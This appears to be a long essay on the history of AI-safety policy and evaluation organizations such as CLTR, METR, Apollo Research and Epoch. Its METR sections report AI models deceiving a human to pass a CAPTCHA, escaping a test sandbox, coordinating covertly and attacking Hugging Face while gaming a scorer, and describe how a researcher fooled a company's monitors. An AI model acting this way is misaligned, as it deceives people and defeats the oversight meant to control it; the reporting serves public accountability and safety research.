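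Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which was first called Alpenglow and had taken its present name by June 2021. Mercer, a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a speechwriter in its Secretary of State's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Before that, he helped run a public affairs consultancy in London. Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to the same centre's *Sophie Dannreuther*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an early donor, had given CLTR more than $2.8 million by June 2022.

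CLTR's method reflected its founders' experience. The British government settles much of its policy at fixed points, such as Spending Reviews, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Officials can use a proposal almost as it stands if it arrives a few months beforehand, includes a cost, and is aimed at a particular department. If the same idea is in an academic paper, someone has to turn it into a proposal first. CLTR did this by asking researchers for the substance and turning it into short recommendations. It also offered officials meetings with the experts or a policy workshop.

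Under the law of England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in law or policy that helps its charitable purpose, as long as it does not exist for a political purpose or support a party. Extra rules apply to spending before elections, but there is no fixed cap on lobbying like the one a US 501(c)(3) can face. A British group therefore has less reason than an American one to put its research and lobbying in separate organizations.

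### What *Future Proof* asked for

CLTR's best-known report, *Future Proof*, came out on 2 June 2021, while Britain was emerging from the pandemic. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) argued that public willingness to prepare for the next disaster would fade, so the government should act within twelve months. They concentrated on biosecurity and AI because policymakers paid less attention to these than to climate change or nuclear weapons. They rated the government's attention to each subject green, amber or red (AI got amber) and costed many of their proposals for the coming Spending Review.

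The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also had help launching *Future Proof*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called for more public research funding on the same day. Penny Mordaunt, a minister, spoke that week about making the UK the most resilient nation on earth, and CLTR used her speech to introduce its recommendations. In the United States, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to world leaders. A week after publication, the investor Matt Clifford interviewed Mercer and Dannreuther for a podcast episode also called *Future Proof*. The interview was mostly about biosecurity, but it meant Clifford already knew CLTR's argument when he helped organize the Bletchley Park summit two years later as one of the Prime Minister's two representatives.

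The AI chapter came from Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge; Markus Anderljung of GovAI; and Jade Leung, who worked on governance at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. GovAI counted the chapter among its 2021 publications. CLTR's role was to put this research into a form the Treasury could use.

The table compares the chapter's five requests, and a sixth from the section on research funding, with the first progress report of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government set up the taskforce in 2023 to test the most capable AI models.

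| Request in June 2021 | Annual cost | Position in the taskforce's report, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 | Narrower: tests of the risks from leading models |
| Bring technical AI experts into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million | Similar: direct hiring into one department |
| Keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons | none given | Absent |
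| Stress-test AI systems, especially in defence | £200,000 | Different: tests of companies' models |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | none given | Absent |
| Provide free computing power for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses | £35 million | Narrower: computing for the taskforce's own staff |

The request about autonomous weapons was typical of the chapter. The ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No system in development could do that, so the definition covered nothing that diplomats might want to restrict. An official could agree with this without having any opinion on superintelligence. The authors warned that a human-level AI with the wrong goals would be an extreme risk, but none of their requests depended on that warning.

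None of the requests would have restricted an AI company either. One of the three authors worked for an AI company, which is a reason for some suspicion, but doubts about regulating AI were common throughout the field in 2021 and could explain the omission just as well. The biosecurity chapter was bolder and included a call to regulate DNA synthesis machines.

### Adoption or coincidence

Of CLTR's requests, technical hiring is the one the government most plausibly adopted, though the timing counts against this. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wrote in the progress report that when he arrived in June 2023, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher. CLTR had asked for experts two years earlier, at a cost that was trivial for any department, but the large change in hiring came only after ChatGPT's release.

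The idea was also older than *Future Proof*. *A policy professional’s perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019 posted in 2022, had already recommended better hiring of technical staff, secondments between government and universities, and a longer view in the national risk register, all ideas taken from nuclear safety. *Future Proof* modelled its staffing scheme on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists with legislators, and officials could have found the same examples themselves.

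The requests on risk management have a similar problem. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues asked for a government Chief Risk Officer who could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. Parliament's own report on extreme risks, as summarized in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, mainly advised relying less on forecasting particular disasters and more on general preparedness. The two reports cover similar subjects, but their proposals overlap much less. A parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, six months before *Future Proof* did, and the government had declined.

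CLTR may still have made such ideas easier to adopt by repeating them to the right people. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer applied the same method to another government review in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022), which included a plan for the UK to start work on extreme risks with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, possibly as a first step towards a treaty. The similarities in the table do not show that an official acted because of CLTR, and the two-year gap suggests its advice was not enough by itself.

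### The AI policy unit

CLTR then began to hire the researchers whose work it had been presenting. Whittlestone became head of AI policy, one of the first two hires beyond the founding team (Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*). She started in March, most probably of 2022, and her job was to develop and advocate for the organization's main AI recommendations. She had previously worked at the Behavioural Insights Team, where she advised departments on their use of evidence (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Jess Whittlestone*). Cassidy Nelson, who had co-led FHI's biosecurity team and contributed to the biosecurity chapter of *Future Proof*, became head of biosecurity policy (Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*).

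Through Jess Whittlestone, CLTR helped produce research as well as pass it on to government. GovAI's page on Whittlestone lists her as an affiliate and features two 2023 papers she helped write, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which deals with testing models for dangerous capabilities. The same person could now help write the research and then recommend it to the government. This saves time and avoids misunderstandings, but an official who wants an independent opinion of the research will have to ask someone else.

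### From the community into the state

The UK government changed course quickly in 2023. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street (Perrigo, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). Hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, soon after that letter, Sunak announced an AI summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

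The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its progress report on 7 September, eleven weeks after work began. Hogarth said its new researchers included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). He said the team now had more than 50 years of combined experience with frontier AI, up from three in June. This measure is flattering, since a handful of experienced people would be enough to reach it. David Krueger, who led a group at Cambridge working partly on AI alignment, was helping to plan the research programme.

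Some organizations appeared in the report more than once. The taskforce planned to work with Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety as outside groups, and it also employed people with experience at them. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, sat on the advisory board, and ARC Evals, which began as that centre's evaluations team, was a partner. Hogarth wanted a neutral body to test models so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". The taskforce was independent of the companies in this sense, but much less independent of the safety researchers whose concerns it was supposed to assess. Its appointments followed the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but a policy that covers individuals can't easily address a shared outlook among staff.

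The taskforce also drew on people from outside the community. Three of the seven initial advisers were national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and another was a practising doctor. The taskforce's director came from the Prime Minister's office. The cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits was a partner, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects.

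Hogarth did not mention CLTR in his progress report. Such a report would not cover private briefings, and it also omits GovAI's secondments to the same department. Even so, the community's clearest route into the taskforce was the hiring of technical researchers, and CLTR's published recommendations had much less visible effect.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that by October Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, the summit on 1 and 2 November produced the Bletchley Declaration, as well as agreements to test companies' models before release and to set up an international expert panel. Britain had no plans for specific AI legislation. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since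 renamed the AI Security Institute, so the staff it had recruited in a hurry now worked for a lasting government body.

### The charge of capture

The network drew criticism before the summit. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke wrote an article for Politico headlined "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites it to support a broader complaint that concern about existential risk drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing and from enforcing existing laws. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) was much ruder, claiming that "weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

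In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, acknowledged complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus", but thought the Prime Minister deserved credit for trying to lead. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, he pointed to the attendance of the US vice president, the president of the European Commission and the heads of the main AI companies. He added that the event would have looked strange to anyone who didn't think technology companies ruled the world.

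The critics were right that a small set of organizations was unusually well represented, and the taskforce's own list of staff and partners supports them. The claim that this network caused the government's change of course is weaker, because Sunak also heard directly from people who didn't need a think tank's introduction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The community's influence is hard to separate completely from that of the companies, because the two had been sharing staff and co-writing papers for years. Gill's defence leaves AI Now's complaint largely unanswered, since a well-attended summit can still focus on the wrong risks.

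"Capture" also exaggerates what the community gained. It got a testing body and a prominent place for its concerns in international diplomacy, but no binding rules for AI companies.

Later criticism has focused more on the government's closeness to those companies. When Clifford took a job at Anthropic, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* treated the move as a sign of how much British technology policy depended on America. Clifford had also been vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Civil service rules on later employment are meant to limit such conflicts, but companies will still want people who know how the government makes decisions.

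### CLTR's funding and current work

CLTR now has more secure funding. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* records a grant of £4 million over three years, plus an offer to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, it would have £10 million in all, including £7 million from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* dates CLTR's announcement of a grant and match fund, probably the same funding, to October 2024.

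In a later job advertisement, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience still described its work as targeted advice to governments and other institutions, with an emphasis on the UK. The UK government has become more enthusiastic about AI since 2023. The New Statesman reported that Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential risk, presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems.

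## Organizations that test models: ARC Evals and Apollo Research

ARC Evals was a small project inside a research non-profit when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release. Later, in 2023, it was one of the outside groups that worked with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. Since renamed METR, it has examined unreleased models at several of the largest AI companies, but only with the companies' consent.

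### Why testing needed its own organizations

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI would require a developer to take certain precautions if its model can do certain dangerous things, so someone has to find out what the model can do. The developer knows the model best, but it may lose money if it finds a dangerous capability. ARC Evals argued on its website that a company should not decide alone whether to release an AI system it has made if the system poses a significant risk of global catastrophe.

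Suitable tests were also scarce. AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of problems. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, pointed out that these problems are mostly short and self-contained, such as multiple-choice questions. Such problems give little idea of what a model could do over a hundred steps with an email account and a debit card. Better tests require engineers, computing power and confidential agreements with AI companies, and a group set up to write policy papers would have had few of these resources.

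### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Beth Barnes's evaluations project began there in 2022. Christiano and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky advised the project, but it was largely separate from ARC's other work. Open Philanthropy had given ARC more than $260,000 by July 2022. ARC also received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation but returned the money (Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*).

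OpenAI and Anthropic gave the project early access to GPT-4 and Claude. Barnes's team wanted to know whether a model could replicate autonomously, which meant keeping itself running on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself. It would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage from a model that could do this and also resist being shut down.

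The researchers ran the model in a loop. They gave it a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and told it that it could run code on a remote machine, control a web browser and reason in writing. The model then wrote its next action. If the action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and gave the model the result. If it could do harm, they simulated the result. When the model sent an email, for instance, a researcher received it and replied in place of the real recipient. The team also noted where the model got stuck and made small changes to its instructions to see whether it would then succeed.

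In the best-known episode, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats this as sophisticated social engineering, but notes that the model had a great deal of human help.

The main question was whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, and OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at it. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the model made things up and its complex plans often went off course.

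This was weaker reassurance than it sounds. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further for the tasks, which might have improved its performance. ARC also never tested the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI said ARC would need to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could judge the risk reliably, but released GPT-4 without waiting for this.

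METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should regard GPT-4 or Claude as "audited". It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered them, so the testers had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, even if it was alarming. Nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

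### The first detailed study

Later in 2023 the team published its methods. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude. Each agent combined a language model with a program that carried out the actions the model chose. Three of the four could also hand part of a job to a fresh copy of themselves.

The agents attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. Others were to create a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service and count the dogs in a picture. One of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university password with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted any emails.

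The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name as the target student and based its email on that person's interests.

Human overseers generally gave no help, but they overrode refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, which was usually enough to get it to continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run, in about 6% of the agent's actions.

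The researchers had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so the four agents' failures were good evidence that they were far from being able to replicate. The failures were much weaker evidence about the underlying models, because someone could build a better agent from the same model by fine-tuning it or improving the program around it. The researchers also warned that their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone tested those models during training.

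A negative result soon goes out of date, so an outside evaluator has to keep returning to the same companies for access.

### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC within months. On 4 December it took the name METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Updates* describes the move as the end of an incubation period at ARC. The project already had its own leader and kind of work, so independence was a fairly natural step. Like GovAI, METR became a 501(c)(3). In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research.

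### Writing policies as well as tests

A week after announcing the spinout, ARC Evals published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed a kind of safety policy for AI companies. A responsible scaling policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable without better protections. The company needs evaluations to know when it has reached that point. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was keeping its commitments, and to prevent rushed or secretive changes to the policy.

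Anthropic published a policy of this kind in the same month. It credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and called the group's expertise "instrumental" in designing the company's evaluation procedures. ARC Evals, which had already tested Claude, thus also helped write the rules for deciding when future versions of Claude would be too dangerous.

Earlier in 2023, ARC Evals said it did not advocate faster or slower AI progress and aimed only to assess risks accurately. It was considering voluntary safety standards, and perhaps a certificate for companies that met them, but was not sure it would go ahead. By September it was calling responsible scaling policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes.

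This position was disputed. The Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) lists one post titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and another that calls them "Risk Management Done Wrong". *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objected to the name and proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. It also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that people were confusing ARC Evals' ideal policy with the one Anthropic had adopted. If he was right, ARC Evals' reputation was making Anthropic's policy look better than it was.

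The double role also gave ARC Evals an interest in the outcome, because it was promoting a system that depended on the kind of test it produced. Announcing later that such tests were not informative enough would have been awkward. But very few people in 2023 had tried to run these tests, and someone without that experience might well have written a template that required measurements nobody could make. To its credit, the team was frank about how little its own results could rule out.

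This work probably influenced the companies more than most of the community's papers did, though it wasn't lobbying, because the policies were voluntary. METR's *Careers* page says most major AI developers have now adopted such policies. METR has also advised governments, including through five responses to US agencies between June 2023 and March 2025.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 with a narrower focus. It said it would concentrate on deception, meaning cases where a model appears to be aligned but isn't (Apollo Research, 2023). Such a model might behave well only during testing, so behavioural tests alone could miss the problem. Apollo therefore planned to combine them with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

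Apollo Research started with eight researchers and engineers, and Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy paid much of the early cost, giving $1,535,480 in June 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023)) and another $2,178,700 later (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support*). For the Bletchley Park summit, Apollo prepared a demonstration that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure, according to its first-year review (Apollo Research, 2024).

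Apollo combined measurement and policy from the beginning. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, it said it wanted to audit AI companies and help policymakers draft rules on auditing. Officials need technical help with such rules, but a law that requires audits would also create work for auditors like Apollo.

Apollo's plans for its legal form differed from METR's. Apollo meant to leave its sponsor after 6 to 12 months, and was at first undecided between becoming a non-profit and a for-profit company. By the time of its funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it had decided to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, within a year. It was considering private investment in case evaluations turned out to be profitable. That would make it less dependent on philanthropists, but its customers would probably include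 the companies whose models it tested.

### Payment, secrecy and independence

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models. One investigation in 2026 used about $400,000 of free credits. When METR spends credits on testing a company's models, the company is mainly giving it access to what it is testing, so these credits are not much like income. But METR also uses free credits for its engineering and other research, and it would have to pay for that usage if the companies withdrew the credits.

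The companies' control over access is a bigger problem than money. METR's *Featured Research* marks each risk assessment as done either in partnership with a company or without company involvement. Of the 22 assessments listed from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR usually can't study an unreleased model against the developer's wishes, and a company that disliked its reports could stop inviting it.

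Personal connections made the early tests look less independent too. Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the foundation he helped lead funded ARC. These connections may have helped a tiny team get access that strangers could not, and they do not show that anyone softened a result. But the tests were under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders had little way to check.

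METR still keeps a good deal secret. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames for it. The companies would share much less without this protection. But the policy also covers METR's relationships with the companies, its policy work and its funding, which an outsider judging METR's independence would want to know about.

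### Inside the companies

The companies now give METR much more access and information than they did in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, and told it how they used those models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's posts on the subject.

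According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

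As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning the companies can read, would find it very hard to do the same. Outside access was useful here because Anthropic had little reason to publicize the weak points in its own monitoring.

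### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test, gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to independently assess what the models had done.

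*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. In 2023, by contrast, ARC Evals' agents struggled to use the internet well enough to look up the right student.

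The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out, for a total of six days. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Three people could not read them all in the time they had, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, although they called those agents "often-unreliable".

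OpenAI also excluded the compromise of its own infrastructure, earlier incidents during training, and its plans for preventing a repeat from the investigation's scope. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed that report to include 30 direct extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

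The best evidence for the independence objection is a footnote in the report, in which an evaluator acknowledged that its need for future access had influenced how it presented its work. The investigators wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests those were wrong.

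A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested a law requiring this after serious incidents. METR also thought a thorough investigation required more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

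METR is now much better placed to do this kind of work. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It also has a paid contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident.

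In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR had already tried short versions of this. In October it published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Evaluators who stay longer could notice problems that a company would not think to show a visitor. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can ask the evaluators to leave.

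## Organizations that supply trend data and polls: Epoch and the AI Policy Institute

METR's tests show what a particular AI model can do. People who argue for a policy usually also want to know how fast AI is developing and whether voters would support the policy. Epoch, which started in 2022, collects data on AI trends and promised to stay neutral on policy. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which started in 2023, polls Americans with the stated aim of getting AI regulated.

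### From a research project to Epoch

Epoch began as a data collection project with no organization of its own. In early 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the computing power used to train 123 notable AI systems since the 1950s. The six authors listed six different institutions. Lennart Heim, who later joined GovAI's Policy Team, listed GovAI. Open Philanthropy funded the lead author, Jaime Sevilla, and Heim did part of the work on a summer fellowship at Stanford.

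All six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded Epoch in April 2022, with Sevilla as director. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, information that funders, policymakers and technical researchers needed for planning. It worked closely with the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.96 million, and it soon had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees (Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*).

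Epoch turned the study's dataset into a public database of AI models that records details such as each model's size, training data and training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often don't publish this number, so Epoch estimates it.

### How to estimate training compute

One method works from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula:

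**training compute = running time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization rate**

The peak speed, in operations per second, comes from the manufacturer. The utilization rate is the fraction of that speed that the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. When the developer had not reported a rate, Epoch suggested assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

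Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said it had trained one version, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", which is the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips would do in a day. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With 30% utilization, the estimate is:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

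Only the number of chip-days came from OpenAI. Epoch assumed the utilization rate and the number format (16-bit), which determines the chip's peak speed. If utilization had been 50%, the total would have been two-thirds higher.

The other method counts operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, processing a token (a short piece of text) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Epoch prefers this method when it has enough information, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

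Epoch grades each entry by how wrong it might be. It expects 90% of its "confident" entries to be within a factor of three of the true value, and 90% of its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. GPT-4's entry is speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about its training. Such errors matter little for a trend in which compute grew by about 19 orders of magnitude over 70 years, but much more if a government uses a fixed amount of compute to decide which models to regulate, as the US did in its October 2023 executive order.

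### How fast compute was growing

Before the 2022 study, published estimates of recent growth disagreed enormously. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later analysis added seven models and argued that growth had then stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues had far more data and found three trends:

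| Period | Models | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The early growth roughly matched Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010 with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and compute then doubled about every six months. That is much slower than OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000, while OpenAI's multiplies it by about 200,000.

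The large-scale trend was the weakest part of the study. The researchers first chose by intuition which models belonged to it, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2015, and then found a statistical rule that fitted their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction, and warned that the slower growth of large models might be noise because the sample was so small.

They were right to be cautious. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. These models differ from the large-scale group in 2022, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is little sign of the earlier slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* offers a closer comparison with the study's main result. In September 2025, it put compute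 growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, which still means doubling about every six months, so the finding held up after three more years.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same number of operations. But it is easier to measure than capability, which makes it attractive to regulators.

### Use by governments

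The best evidence that policymakers have used Epoch's work is its own list of clients. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted Epoch in 2024–25, and the EU AI Office bought technical consultations in 2026. The list does not describe the advice or what officials did with it. Officials elsewhere had seen the research much earlier, since the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, featured the compute study within months of its publication.

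Epoch AI can estimate how many models a compute threshold would cover. It estimated that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule meant for a few exceptional models could therefore cover hundreds within five years. Epoch says it would tell a regulator this and explain that keeping the rule narrow requires raising the threshold, but would not recommend a policy.

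### AIPI's first polls

AIPI had a policy aim from the start. Its co-founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, had co-founded two companies and researched military strategy and catastrophic risk. In August 2023 he launched the institute with a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In it, AIPI said the field had no organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend legislation. AIPI would use polls to get to know lawmakers and to put pressure on them. Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public had valid concerns and wanted regulation, so a poll showing an unconcerned public would have worked against it.

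The polling firm YouGov ran the first survey online from 18 to 21 July 2023, with 1,001 voters and a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The table gives the wording of some questions and the main answers, as recorded in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI.

| Statement or choice | Answers |
|---|---|
| "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | Extremely likely 28%, very likely 25%, somewhat likely 33%, not at all likely 7% |
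| "Threat to the existence of the human race" | Extremely concerned 24%, very concerned 19%, somewhat concerned 33%, not at all concerned 18% |
| "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" | Agreed 82%, disagreed 13% |
| "It would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | Agreed 62%, disagreed 26% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence" | Slow down 72%, more quickly 12% |
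| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | Supported 49%, opposed 25% |

AIPI's press release made the results sound stronger than they were. It said 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but this included the 33% who thought it only somewhat likely. It also said 76% thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, but only 43% were very or extremely concerned about this.

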